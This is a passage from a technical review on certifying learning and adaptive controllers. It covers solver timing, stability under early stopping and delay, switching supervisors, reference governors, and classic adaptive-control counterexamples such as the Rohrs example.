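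The method was tested on a controller that balances a pendulum on a cart. The controller predicts 10 steps ahead and runs on a small 84 MHz processor. The analysis found 89,149 regions in 14 seconds, and timing one problem from each took about ten minutes. The slowest took 136,809 processor cycles, or 1.6 ms. A million randomly chosen problems all took exactly the predicted number of cycles. A commercial static analyser gave a limit of 5.7 million cycles, or 68 ms, which is about 40 times as high. With a deadline of 10 ms, an engineer who relied on the static limit would have rejected a controller that is fast enough.

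The effort grows quickly with the prediction horizon:

| Steps predicted | Regions | Problems timed after removing redundant ones | Analysis and timing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,003 | 900 | 6 seconds | 0.6 ms |
| 10 | 89,149 | 52,637 | 6 minutes | 1.6 ms |
| 14 | 1,543,888 | 1,020,459 | 2.7 hours | 3.8 ms |

The result depends on three assumptions. The processor must start each solve in a known state, which Arnström and colleagues ensured by emptying its instruction cache. Nothing may interrupt the solver while it runs, a strict requirement for a computer that also handles sensors and communications. The quadratic program must keep the same matrices, so a learner that updates the model would need a new analysis after every update. The analysis takes 14 seconds or more, far too long to repeat at each control step.

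Solvers whose iteration count does not depend on the data may therefore suit learning controllers better. In *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP*, Wu, Che and colleagues (2025) present an interior-point method, which approaches the solution from inside the permitted region. Its certified number of iterations grows with the square root of the number of variables. The method is five times as fast as their earlier certified solver. Mehrotra's method, a popular alternative, trades guaranteed convergence for speed.

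The new solver handles only separate upper and lower limits on each variable. This covers actuator limits, but generally not limits on the plant's state, such as a maximum pitch angle. According to *Time-Certified and Efficient NMPC via Koopman Operator*, a certified solver for general quadratic programs exists, but its guarantee makes it notably slower in practice.

### What happens when the solver stops early

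If the solver cannot finish in time, the controller can apply the solver's best answer so far. The usual stability theory assumes an exact solution at every step. *A Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Perspective on Gradient-Based Optimization* (2026) points out that this theory no longer applies when the solver stops early, however the engineer formulated the problem.

The control loop may be stable even if the solver does not converge before its deadline. In time-distributed optimisation, the solver keeps its last answer and improves it with a fixed number of iterations at each control step. *Time Distributed Optimization for Model Predictive Control* (Liao-McPherson, Nicotra and Kolmanovsky, 2019) analyses the plant and the solver as two systems that disturb each other. The solver's error pushes the plant away from its ideal path, and the plant's motion changes the problem the solver is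 working on.

Suppose a deviation x grows by 50% per step without control. The exact solution is the input −1.2x, which cuts the deviation to 0.3 of its size at each step. The solver starts from its previous answer, and each iteration multiplies its remaining error by η. If it performs ℓ iterations per step, the combined loop is stable exactly when 1.5·η^ℓ is below 1. For the well-conditioned problem above, with η = 0.818, the results are as follows:

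| Iterations per control step | Average change in the deviation per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Grows by 11% |
| 2 | Grows by 0.2% |
| 3 | Shrinks by 9% |
| Exact solution | Shrinks by 70% |

Three iterations per step are enough for stability, although reducing the solver's error 1,000-fold takes 35. With η = 0.998, stability requires 203 iterations per step, which take 4.1 ms, whereas an accurate solution takes 69 ms. The controller could therefore meet its 10 ms deadline. If it used the full 10 ms to run 500 iterations, the deviation would shrink by about 26% per step. The loop would recover more slowly than with exact solutions, so the applicant would have to compare its recovery time with the one in the stability claim.

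An exact calculation like this is rarely possible when inputs have limits. Liao-McPherson, Skibik and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Closed-Loop Stability for Linear Model Predictive Control*, use a small-gain condition instead. One gain measures how strongly solver errors affect the plant, and the other measures how strongly the plant's motion affects the solver. If the product of the gains is below 1, disturbances fade as they pass around the loop. This leads to a minimum number of iterations of the form

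ℓ > ln(1 + c)/ln(1/η)

where c combines the sensitivities of the plant and the problem. In the example above, a solver error e leads to a lasting deviation of at most e/(1 − 0.3). The exact input changes by 1.2 times the movement of the plant, which is at most twice the largest deviation. This makes c = 2.4/0.7 ≈ 3.43. The formula then requires 8 iterations for the fast solver, where 3 are enough, and 745 for the slow one, where 203 are enough. The 745 iterations would take 14.9 ms, so the small-gain proof fails to certify a design that would in fact be stable and on time.

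Liao-McPherson and colleagues calculated a minimum of 4 to 10 iterations for a stable benchmark plant with four state variables. For an unstable pendulum on a cart, the minimum was about 3,000 to 4,000 iterations of an accelerated method for many settings of the controller. Their formula for this minimum followed the same trend as their simulations but was somewhat conservative. It applies to a known linear plant with limits on its inputs but not its state, and only within a region around the target.

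They also describe ways to reduce the required number of iterations. Rescaling the variables can lower the curvature ratio without adding computation during operation. A shorter prediction horizon also reduces the number, but it shrinks the set of starting states from which the controller can recover. A higher penalty on control inputs helps when the plant is stable. With the pendulum, which is unstable, raising the penalty eventually has the opposite effect because the controller reacts too weakly.

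The iteration limit can also vary during operation. *Uniting Iteration Limits for Mixed-Integer Quadratic MPC* (2026) proves asymptotic stability for a controller that switches between a high limit, which stabilises the plant from any starting state, and a low limit, which works only near the target. Switching reduces the average computing time, but the high limit applies after a large disturbance, when there is least time to spare, so the optimiser must still be able to complete that many iterations before the deadline.

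For nonlinear plants, *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) divides the starting states into regions, computes how far the controller's cost exceeds the optimum at 165 sampled states in each region, and fits an upper bound. The aim is to show practical stability, meaning that the state ends up near the target but not necessarily at it. With the chosen settings and 99% confidence, the bound fails for at most 5% of the states in a region. A certifier would have to check whether those 5% include the states that follow a fault.

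### From the proof to the program

The proofs so far use exact arithmetic, but a processor rounds almost every result. Suppose rounding changes the solver's guess by at most r in each iteration. The error then satisfies

|xₖ₊₁| ≤ ρ·|xₖ| + r

so the proof guarantees only that it falls to about r/(1 − ρ). That is 5.5·r for a curvature ratio of 10 and 500·r for a ratio of 1,000. Single-precision arithmetic, which is common on small processors, rounds numbers near 100 by up to about 0.000004. If each iteration adds one such error, the second solver has a guaranteed accuracy of only 0.002. More iterations do not improve it.

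Rounding can do more harm in an active-set solver, because a tiny error can change whether the solver adds or removes a limit. According to *Lift, Partition, and Project* (2022), certificates based on exact arithmetic may then underestimate the number of iterations. In the worst case, the solver returns to an earlier guess and cycles forever, even though the certificate gives a finite number.

The certificate also comes from a numerical program. In the gradient descent example, the exact value of ρ² is 81/121 ≈ 0.66942. If the program returned 0.669, the top-left entry of the combined matrix would be about +0.0004 and the proof would fail. The remedy is to choose a slightly slower rate, write all the numbers as fractions and check the matrix condition exactly.

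Even a correct proof covers only the algorithm, which still has to be implemented in code. In FOMTools, an AI coding agent translates the algorithm into C or other low-level code and then speeds it up. The resulting C solvers ran up to 162 times as fast as ordinary Python versions. After each stage, the package compares the program's results with a reference calculation on sampled inputs. Every generated solver passed, but Ranjan and colleagues state that these finite tests do not prove equivalence. A program that passes them could still fail on an untested input.

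Formal verification can close this gap. An engineer adds the proved property to the source code as an invariant, a statement that must be true every time the program reaches a certain line. For gradient descent, the invariant before iteration k could be

distance to the solution ≤ ρᵏ·D + r/(1 − ρ)

where D is the largest possible starting distance. The program does not know the solution, so the solution appears only in the annotation. A proof tool then checks that the invariant holds at the start and that one iteration preserves it, including the rounding error. By induction, it holds after all 35 iterations. The tool must also show that the loop always ends and that the program never divides by zero or reads outside its memory.

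The compiler then translates the source code into machine instructions. Some compiler settings reorder arithmetic to save time, which changes the rounding. An applicant can use a compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the program's behaviour, or verify the machine code directly. Compiler settings also affect timing. Arnström and colleagues found that full optimisation greatly reduced the number of cycles, so a measured worst case applies only to the exact machine code the engineers timed.

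A learning controller must also check the proof's assumptions whenever its model changes. Before accepting an update, it can verify that the new problem's curvature still lies between m and L. For a quadratic cost, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the Hessian matrix is a safe upper limit on the curvature and is quick to compute. The lower limit is even easier to obtain in the formulation that Liao-McPherson and colleagues use, because the penalty on control inputs guarantees a minimum curvature whatever model the learner supplies. If an update fails the check, the controller can keep the previous model or recompute the step size. If it recomputes the step size, it must also check the time budget again, because a larger ratio of L to m means more iterations.

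## Algorithms that guarantee both low regret and stability

Several algorithms have proofs of both low regret and closed-loop stability. In each, a separate mechanism, such as a test on the state or a fixed feedback controller, keeps the plant stable, and the learner improves performance within the limits that mechanism sets.

### Switching among candidate controllers

A designer who does not know a drone's mass could prepare one controller for each of several possible masses. A supervisor then applies one controller at a time and learns which is best, although some may be unstable on the actual drone. *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees* (Li, Preiss and colleagues, 2023) presents such a supervisor, called Exp3-ISS. It combines the Exp3 algorithm with a test for input-to-state stability (ISS). Exp3 is a standard algorithm for choosing among options when the learner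 sees only the loss of the option it chose.

The engineer must know the largest possible disturbance w and three numbers, κ, ρ and β, for which at least one candidate satisfies

‖xₜ‖ ≤ κ·ρᵗ·‖x₀‖ + β·w

from every starting state. Here κ limits the overshoot, ρ (below 1) sets the speed of recovery, and β measures the sensitivity to disturbances. The algorithm works in batches of τ steps:

1. It draws a candidate at random, favouring those with low costs so far.
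2. It applies the candidate and, after every step, compares the state with the limit above, taking the start of the batch as time zero.
3. If the state exceeds the limit, it removes the candidate permanently and starts a new batch.
4. At the end of a batch, it updates the probabilities of the remaining candidates. It divides the measured cost by the probability of the draw, because rarely drawn candidates supply little data.

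Suppose κ = 5, ρ = 0.9, β·w = 0.5 and the state starts at 1. A candidate that makes the state grow by 50% per step fails the test at step 4, when the state is 5.1 and the limit is 3.8. A second candidate, which makes the state grow by 10% per step, fails at step 10, when the state is 2.6. The test is less sensitive near the target. If the state starts at 0.01, the second candidate passes all 26 steps of a batch because the state stays within the allowance for disturbances. If the supervisor draws it again for the next batch, it fails at step 17, when the state is 0.6.

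The stability theorem requires a batch length of at least

τ ≥ log(2√2·κ)/(−log ρ)

which is 26 steps for κ = 5 and ρ = 0.9. At this length κ·ρ^τ is at most 1/(2√2), so a candidate that passes a full batch leaves the state at no more than 35% of its starting size, plus the allowance for disturbances. With much shorter batches, the supervisor could switch during one controller's overshoot and add the next controller's overshoot to it.

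With such batches, Li and colleagues prove finite gain, here a bound on the sum of the state's sizes over T steps:

Σ‖xₜ‖ ≤ β·w·(T + α·J) + c·(L_f·(1 + L_π)·κ)^M

J is the number of batches, M is the number of candidates that violate the limit, and α and c do not depend on T. The constants L_f and L_π bound how strongly the plant and the controllers respond to a change in their inputs. If the batches lengthen as T grows, the average size of the state approaches β·w, as it would with a stabilising controller used from the start. The last term also disappears from the average, but the airframe still has to withstand the states that term accounts for.

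That term comes from the unstable candidates. A candidate can pass the test while the state grows to κ times its starting size, and one more step can multiply the state by L_f·(1 + L_π) before the supervisor reacts. Li and colleagues assume that L_f and L_π are at least 1, so with κ = 5 the factor per unstable candidate is at least 10. Even without disturbances, the guarantee would allow a deviation of 1 degree to reach 10 degrees before the supervisor rejects the first unstable candidate and 100 degrees before it rejects the second. A stabilising controller that takes over could then multiply the deviation by another factor of 5.

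Li and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials of a drone moving in a vertical plane, with 81 candidate controllers and an inaccurate estimate of the drone's mass. Exp3 with batches but without the stability test produced large spikes. An older method, which keeps the first stabilising controller it finds, had smaller deviations at the beginning, but its regret grew in proportion to time because it never searched for a better controller. A certifier might still prefer the older method because it stops trying unproven controllers as soon as one works.

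If every candidate fails, Exp3-ISS stops. Li and colleagues suggest relaxing κ, ρ and β and starting again, which in flight would mean trying the unstable candidates a second time. They leave plants that change over time to future work. *Online Bandit Nonlinear Control with Dynamic Batch Length and Adaptive Learning Rate* (2024) covers plants that change a limited number of times. Its algorithm resets the learned weights at each change.

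*Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (Sun and Jadbabaie, 2026) covers systems whose sensors measure only part of the state. The true plant must be one of N known linear models. The supervisor finds the matching controller in a number of steps that grows as N·log²N, whereas Sun and Jadbabaie's earlier method could keep using an unstable controller for a number of consecutive steps that grows as N². However, the proof guarantees only a 2 in 5 chance of detecting an unstable controller in any one episode, so the supervisor may apply the same unstable controller several times.

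The cost of rejecting unstable candidates disappears if the engineer knows the plant and admits only stabilising controllers. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, use the observed motion to work out the effect of each disturbance, then replay it in a simulation of every other candidate. The learner can therefore compare all the candidates without trying them. Switching can still destabilise the plant, as in the gain-scheduling example, so the supervisor must keep each controller for more than log κ/log(1/ρ) steps. Then, at every step,

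‖xₜ‖ ≤ κ·‖x₀‖ + (κ/(1 − κ·ρ^τ) + 1)·β·w

For κ = 5 and ρ = 0.9, each controller must be held for at least 16 steps, which limits the effect of disturbances to 69 times β·w. Holding each controller for 26 steps lowers this limit to 8.4 times β·w, but the supervisor then takes longer to switch to a better one. An applicant can compare this bound directly with a structural limit. Nakamura and colleagues simulated four controllers that each stabilise the plant, although switching between them can make it unstable.

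### Recomputing the controller over a moving horizon

Predictive control can include regret in its objective. The controller in *On the Guarantees of Minimizing Regret in Receding Horizon* uses the plant's linear model and a bounded set that contains every possible disturbance. Regret here is the controller's cost minus that of a clairvoyant policy, which has access to all future disturbances. The controller looks for a feedback policy that keeps regret below a small multiple γ² of the disturbance energy, plus a constant.

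Suppose the plant starts at zero, the next state is u + w, and the cost is (u + w)² + u². The clairvoyant policy applies u = −w/2 and incurs w²/2. A controller that must act before it sees w does best with u = 0 and incurs w². Its regret is w²/2, so the smallest possible γ² is 0.5.

The constraints, not the regret, guarantee safety. Every plan must keep the states and inputs within their limits for all permitted disturbances, and must end in a terminal region where a backup controller can keep them within those limits under the same disturbances. The next computation can then always find a plan that meets these constraints, because the system can follow the rest of the old plan and then switch to the backup controller. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

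In the numerical experiments, this controller could outperform standard predictive controllers when the disturbances violated those controllers' assumptions, even when it recomputed its plan less often. Under persistent gusts, however, the disturbance energy and the regret bound both grow in proportion to time. The controller also adapts only to disturbances, not to changes in the plant, so the proof no longer applies if damage makes the plant model wrong.

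### Altering the learner's commands

A reference governor is an extra component between a source of commands and a stable control loop. It changes a command only when following it would violate a limit. Nonhoff, Al Torshan and Müller (2024), in *Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems using Online Convex Optimization and a Reference Governor*, use online gradient descent as the source of commands. At each step the learner proposes a target r, and the governor passes on

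vₜ = vₜ₋₁ + a·(r − vₜ₋₁)

where a is the largest number between 0 and 1 that satisfies a safety condition. If the governor held vₜ constant from now on, the plant would have to stay within its limits forever, whatever the permitted disturbances.

For example, suppose a robot at rest has a speed limit of 1 m/s and approaches a new target with a peak speed of 0.37 m/s per metre of distance. If the learner moves the target by 9 metres, the governor passes on only 2.7 metres at first, so a is 0.3. It passes on more as the robot advances.

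Setting a to 0 keeps the previous command, which already satisfied the condition, so the governor always has a safe option. The proof requires of the learner only that its targets lie in a set of safe steady states, which projection ensures. An applicant could therefore replace gradient descent with another learning rule without repeating the safety proof, though the regret bound would need a new proof.

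The engineer must know the linear model, a stabilising feedback controller, the set of possible disturbances and a safe initial command. Nonhoff and colleagues simulated a mobile robot tracking a target, with noisy measurements and a speed limit of 1. The target first moved along a circle and then accelerated. The governor passed on as little as 0.5% of a requested change, and the robot's speed peaked at 0.9712, within the limit. They leave nonlinear and time-varying plants to future work.

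### Adversarial disturbances and costs

In online non-stochastic control, an adversary chooses both the disturbances and the costs. Agarwal and colleagues introduced this problem in 2019 for linear plants with a known model. Since the model is known, the controller can calculate each past disturbance from the plant's motion. As Xu describes it, their controller applies

uₜ = −K₀·xₜ + M₁·wₜ₋₁ + … + M_H·wₜ₋H

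The gain K₀ stabilises the plant and never changes. The learner adjusts only the matrices M₁ to M_H, which determine the response to the last H disturbances.

One example is a plant with a single state variable, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, where the disturbance wₜ has magnitude at most 1, the feedback gain K₀ is 0.5, and the learner adjusts one number M between −1 and 1. The feedback halves the state at every step, while the new disturbance and the learned term together add at most 2. If the state starts at zero, its magnitude therefore never exceeds 4, whatever values of M the learner chooses. The best choice, M = −0.5, cancels what remains of the previous disturbance and keeps the magnitude at or below 1.

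Xu's regret bound for this problem is inversely proportional to the decay margin, the fraction of a disturbance's effect that disappears at each step. A lightly damped plant with a margin of 1% has a bound ten times as large as a plant with a margin of 10%.

Regret in this field usually compares the learner with the best linear feedback controller, which can be a weak benchmark. *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control* considers costs whose minimum is not at zero. If the cost is (x − 5)² and there are no disturbances, every stabilising linear feedback controller drives the state to 0, where the cost is 25 per step. A learner could do the same and have almost no regret, even though a constant input could hold the state at 5, where the cost is zero.

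The proposed benchmark for regret is the best constant input. The learner updates a target state by gradient descent and applies the input that would hold the plant at that state. The plant must already be stable or have a stabilising controller, so that bounded inputs keep the state bounded. Apart from a constant, the regret bound is 4√(1 + 4κ²)/(3γ) times that of ordinary online gradient descent, where γ here is the decay margin. This factor is about 134 when κ = 5 and γ = 0.1.

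*Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control* also lets the learner change the feedback gain. To prevent instability from switching, the learner keeps each gain for log(2κ)/(−log(1 − γ)) steps, or 22 steps with the same κ and γ. The proof that the state stays bounded covers a plant without disturbances. For a disturbed plant, the controller calculates the part of the state caused by disturbances and applies a fixed gain to that part.

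In 50 simulated runs of 500 steps, this method had a lower total cost than Agarwal and colleagues' method. But the simulated plant is stable without any control, and its state shrinks to a third of its size or less at every step. The simulation is therefore a weak test of stability on a difficult plant.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Proved about the state | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3-ISS (Li and colleagues) | κ, ρ and β that at least one candidate satisfies | Finite gain, at a cost exponential in the number of unstable candidates | T^(2/3) plus that cost |
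| Switching with a minimum holding time (Nakamura and colleagues) | The plant, and only stabilising candidates | A bound at every step | √T |
| Moving horizon | Linear model, disturbance set, backup controller | Limits hold at all times | Multiple of the disturbance energy |
| Reference governor (Nonhoff and colleagues) | Linear model, disturbance set, stabilising controller | Limits hold at all times | Path length plus total disturbance |
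| Steady-state benchmark with changing gains | Linear model, stabilising gains | Bounded without disturbances | √T |

### When no stabilising controller is known

Every method in the table starts with a stabilising controller or a pool containing one. Without one, the learner would have to identify the plant while its state may be growing.

A simple approach is to estimate the model by least squares and apply the controller that would be best if the estimate were correct. This can get stuck on a wrong estimate. If the input u is always −0.9 times the state x, a plant with next state 1.2x + u and one with next state 0.75x + 0.5u both multiply the state by 0.3, so the data cannot show which plant is being controlled.

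Shirani Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2018), in *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, solve this by adding random noise to the estimate, which varies the feedback gain. The noise shrinks roughly as t^(−1/4). They prove that regret grows like the sum of the squared errors in the control input. Noise of this size adds about 1/√t to the regret at each step, or about 2√T in total. The information it supplies grows at the same rate as this total, so the squared estimation error falls roughly as 1/√T and adds further regret of order √T. If the noise shrank faster, it would add less regret directly but leave larger estimation errors.

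Simulations of a plant with three state variables matched these rates. However, the algorithm must start with a stabilising controller. Shirani Faradonbeh and colleagues cite an earlier procedure that finds one by applying random feedback gains, but they note that the closed loop can be unstable until this procedure ends.

Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, give an algorithm that needs no stabilising controller to start with, only bounds on the size of the plant's matrices and on how hard the plant is to control. It first sends a very large pulse through each input in turn, so that the response is much larger than the disturbances and the effects of earlier pulses. It then estimates the model from the responses, computes a stabilising controller and waits for the state to decay before it starts to minimise regret.

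The pulses are far too large for any vehicle. Even for a plant with one state variable, one input and the smallest constants the theorem allows, the formulas in the proof give a first pulse about 15 trillion times the largest disturbance. Those constants were chosen for the proof, and a practical design could use smaller ones. But Chen and Hazan leave open whether any algorithm with their regret bound can avoid exponentially large inputs.

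They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a start-up cost that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, d. Their proof uses the system xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + uₜ, which has no disturbances and a matrix A with random entries. The controller can push every state variable directly, so if it knew A, it could bring the state to zero in one step. But each step reveals the effect of A in at most two new directions, those of the current state and the current input. The state keeps acquiring a component in unexplored directions, and the controller can't cancel the resulting motion because it doesn't know how A acts on that component.

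With high probability, the squared size of this component at least doubles at each of the first d/8 steps, and randomised algorithms do no better. With 160 state variables, the state grows more than 700-fold in 20 steps, or a fifth of a second at 100 updates per second.

This is a harsh worst case. Without control, the state in this example grows about sixfold per step, much faster than an aircraft's would between two updates. For a plant with eight or fewer state variables, the formula does not guarantee any growth. Designers also know a good deal about a vehicle's dynamics before it first moves, whereas the theorem assumes they know almost nothing about them.

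A vehicle that must not fail while it learns therefore needs a stabilising controller before its first flight, and in flight the learner should only refine that controller. The theorem applies to a single uninterrupted run without resets or offline simulation, so engineers can avoid its start-up cost by learning in a simulator or on a test rig, where they can restart after the state diverges without losing an aircraft.

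Sudden damage in flight can leave that controller unable to stabilise the aircraft. A pool of controllers designed for foreseeable kinds of damage helps, because the start-up penalty then depends on the number of unstable candidates rather than the number of state variables. But the pool must be small. With κ = 5, a factor of 10 per unstable candidate, an initial deviation of 0.1 degrees and no disturbances, the guaranteed upper limit on the deviation is 5 degrees with one unstable candidate and 50 degrees with two. If the aircraft can tolerate 6 degrees, the pool may contain at most one controller that fails to stabilise the damaged aircraft.

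## Checking the guarantee against delay and unmodelled dynamics

The proofs in the earlier sections assume that the learner receives current measurements and that the plant behaves like its model. Neither assumption holds exactly in service, and a short delay or an unmodelled lag can make a loop unstable even if its proof is correct.

### Delayed measurements

Take gradient descent with step size η on a quadratic cost with curvature L. If the measurements are d steps old, the error follows

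xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ηL·xₖ₋d

and it dies out only if

ηL < 2·sin(π/(2(2d + 1)))

At the edge of stability, the error oscillates with constant amplitude, and its phase advances by an angle φ at each update. The change between consecutive errors then has 2·sin(φ/2) times that amplitude, and its phase is 90 degrees ahead of the error's phase midway between the two updates. The delayed correction produces exactly this change only if φ is 180/(2d + 1) degrees, which gives the formula.

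| Delay in steps | Limit on ηL | Largest step size for L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 0.015 |

With L = 10 and a step size of 0.15, the error halves at every update if there is no delay. With one step of delay, the error oscillates and grows by 22% per update, reaching about 160 times its initial size after 25 updates.

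A test with small steps would not reveal the problem. At a step size of 0.025, a one-step delay speeds up convergence, so that each update eventually multiplies the error by about 0.5 instead of 0.75. *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Staleness* (2024) reports the same effect in a continuous-time model of learning.

That model gives the limit ηL < π/(2d), which is too high for short delays. For d = 1 it allows ηL up to 1.57, so the unstable step size of 0.15 would pass. Adding half a step to the delay brings the formula close to the exact limit. *IGT-OMD* (2026) uses the simpler condition ηL ≤ 1/(2d), which is safe but only about a third of the exact limit for long delays.

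Sensor delay limits how fast the learner can correct errors, even if it updates more often. If a sensor is 50 ms late, the delay spans 5 updates at 100 updates a second and 10 at 200. The permitted step size is about half as large at the higher rate, so the learner can correct errors hardly any faster.

### The Rohrs counterexample

A neglected lag, like a delay, can make a plant respond later than its model predicts. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed how even a small lag of this kind could destabilise the adaptive controllers of the time, despite their stability proofs.

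The designer's model of the plant is y′ = −y + 2u, with output y and control input u. The output should follow a reference model, yₘ′ = −3yₘ + 3r, where r is the command. The controller applies

u = kᵣ·r − K·y

and adjusts both gains using the error e = y − yₘ:

kᵣ′ = −e·r, K′ = e·y

The ideal gains are kᵣ = 1.5 and K = 1. For the designer's model, the Lyapunov function ½e² + (K − 1)² + (kᵣ − 1.5)² falls at the rate 3e², so the error and both gains stay bounded.

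The actual plant has an additional lag between the controller and the part that the designer modelled. The plant receives v instead of u, where

v″ + 30v′ + 229v = 229u

This lag makes the actual plant unstable for any fixed K above about 17, while the designer's model is stable for every positive K. The lag also violates the strictly positive real condition, on which the stability proof depends. Most engineers would consider it harmless because it is heavily damped and about 15 times as fast as the modelled part.

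Rohrs and colleagues started the simulations with gains of K = 0.65 and kᵣ = 1.14, which would keep the system stable if they stayed fixed. They found two ways the system could become unstable.

The command was 0.3 + 1.85·sin(16.1t). At 16.1 radians per second, about 2.6 cycles a second, the plant's response lags by 180 degrees, so corrections push it in the wrong direction. The learning rule multiplies the error by signals that oscillate at the same frequency, and these products have a constant part that keeps moving the gains. The oscillation and the gains grew steadily, and the system diverged within 20 seconds.

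Rohrs and colleagues saw no instability with a command at 8 radians per second. However, when Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues repeated this run in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (2011), the gains briefly entered the unstable range and the output burst before it recovered.

With a constant command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5·sin(8t) in the measured output, the output seemed to settle into a small, steady oscillation. Meanwhile, the gain K drifted upwards, and the loop became unstable in under ten minutes. A constant disturbance eventually had the same effect.

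According to Rohrs and colleagues, the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. A disturbance a tenth as large would therefore take 100 times as long to cause instability, about 15 hours in this example. The output would show no sign of trouble in a one-hour test, although a recording of K would show the drift.

### The dispute and the remedies

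Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) stated in a draft of their paper that these algorithms could not be used for practical adaptive control, because the physical system would eventually become unstable. In the published version, they instead call instability likely and recommend such algorithms only where a known stable backup controller or another "safety net" can guarantee stability.

In a reply that the journal printed after the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström accepted the simulations but blamed the command signal. A constant command can determine only one parameter, and the controller was adjusting two. In the example, every pair of gains with kᵣ = K + 0.5 tracks a constant command exactly, so the tracking error does not distinguish K = 1 from K = 18, and a disturbance can push the gains from one pair to the other. Åström recommended a sufficiently strong low-frequency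 command. If the command cannot be chosen freely, the controller can monitor the excitation and either add test signals or stop adapting when the data are poor.

Rohrs and colleagues had already warned in their paper that excitation does not always prevent instability. The sine wave that destabilised their first simulation counts as sufficiently exciting by the usual definition, so the excitation must also be at frequencies where the model is accurate. Even then, the tolerable modelling error may be extremely small. Both explanations lead to similar demands from a certifier: evidence about the frequencies in the command and a limit on the gains. The two sides also collaborated on *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985), published the same year.

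The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) cites work by Egardt in 1979 and by Ioannou and Kokotovic in 1983 that also found instability caused by unmodelled dynamics or particular disturbances.

Leakage can prevent the drift if it is strong enough. When Hovakimyan and colleagues repeated the first simulation with a leakage rate of 0.2 per second, all signals stayed bounded, but at 0.1 per second the gains still drifted until the loop became unstable. An engineer who knew nothing about the neglected lag could not tell which rate was safe. Even at the higher rate, the shape of the response changed with the size of the command, so testing one command gave little information about the response to others.

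Projection gives a stronger guarantee. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) prove that it keeps all signals bounded for any command and starting state, for a class of neglected dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. They describe most earlier remedies as qualitative or valid only locally. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues explain that such proofs rest on the fact that while projection holds a gain at its limit, the controller behaves like a fixed linear one, so engineers can analyse it with standard methods. The limit must lie in the range of gains that keeps the actual plant stable, so the applicant still needs some knowledge of what the model leaves out.

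Another approach is to calculate how much unmodelled behaviour the loop can tolerate. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) proves that the state of a certain adaptive loop is at most

c·λᵗ·(starting state) + the sum of all past disturbances, each multiplied by c and by λ for every step since it occurred

with λ below 1. Unmodelled dynamics act like a disturbance that grows with the state. If that disturbance is at most a fraction μ of the largest recent state, the small-gain argument guarantees stability when μ·c/(1 − λ) is below 1. With c = 5 and λ = 0.9, for example, the loop tolerates any μ below 2%.

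Li proves a similar result for learners that fit a nonlinear model, possibly a neural network, and gives an explicit threshold for the unmodelled part. A larger network may leave less of the plant unmodelled, but it can also respond more sharply to small changes. This lowers the threshold, so a more accurate model can have a weaker stability guarantee.

### Why the usual margins are not enough

Engineers normally allow for modelling errors with two safety margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain could rise before the loop became unstable. The phase margin is the extra phase lag the loop could tolerate at the frequency where its gain is 1. According to Hovakimyan and colleagues, certification of commercial flight control laws relies on these margins, which are calculated for the gain-scheduled controller at every operating point.

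Both margins describe a linear loop with fixed settings. In the Rohrs example, the gain margin is 17 when K = 1 but only 1.7 when K = 10. Learning can raise K until no margin is left, even if the plant does not change, so a margin measured before take-off may be wrong ten minutes later. Calculating the margins separately for every possible K would not guarantee stability, because switching among settings that are each stable can make the loop unstable, as can happen in gain scheduling.

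The time-delay margin is the largest additional delay the loop can tolerate. It also applies to a nonlinear, changing controller, because an engineer can increase the delay in a simulation until the loop fails.

Hovakimyan and colleagues use a simple example to show how fast learning reduces this margin. The plant is x′ = −x + u + σ, and the learner estimates the unknown disturbance σ at a rate proportional to a gain Γ, then subtracts the estimate from the control input. In this case the adaptive controller is linear, so both margins can be calculated exactly:

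| Adaptation gain Γ | Phase margin | Time-delay margin | Time-delay margin with a 1 rad/s filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18° | 102 ms | 1.41 s |
| 100 | 5.7° | 10 ms | 1.55 s |
| 1,000 | 1.8° | 1 ms | 1.57 s |

Without the filter, the time-delay margin is roughly 1/Γ seconds, so if the sensors, computer and actuators together add 20 ms of delay, Γ must stay below about 50. The gain margin is infinite in every row of the unfiltered design, so an applicant who reported only that margin would miss the risk of instability from delay.

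### L1 adaptive control and its critics

The last column of the table shows the idea behind L1 adaptive control. The learner estimates the uncertainty quickly, but a low-pass filter removes the fast part of the estimate before it reaches the actuators. The design has three components:

1. A predictor runs a model of the plant with the current parameter estimates.
2. A fast learning rule with projection corrects the estimates whenever the prediction differs from the measured state.
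3. The filter passes on only the corrections that are slow enough for the actuators and the model to be reliable.

L1 adaptive control is named after the L1 norm, the largest possible ratio between the peak of a system's output and the peak of its input. If a certain L1 norm, multiplied by a bound on the unknown parameters, is below 1, the state and the control signal stay close to those of a reference system that uses the true parameters and the same filter. The bound on the difference shrinks as 1/√Γ, where Γ is the learning rate, so learning 100 times as fast reduces the bound to a tenth. In the Rohrs example, Hovakimyan and colleagues found that an L1 controller with Γ = 1,000 kept all signals bounded and that its response scaled with the size of the command.

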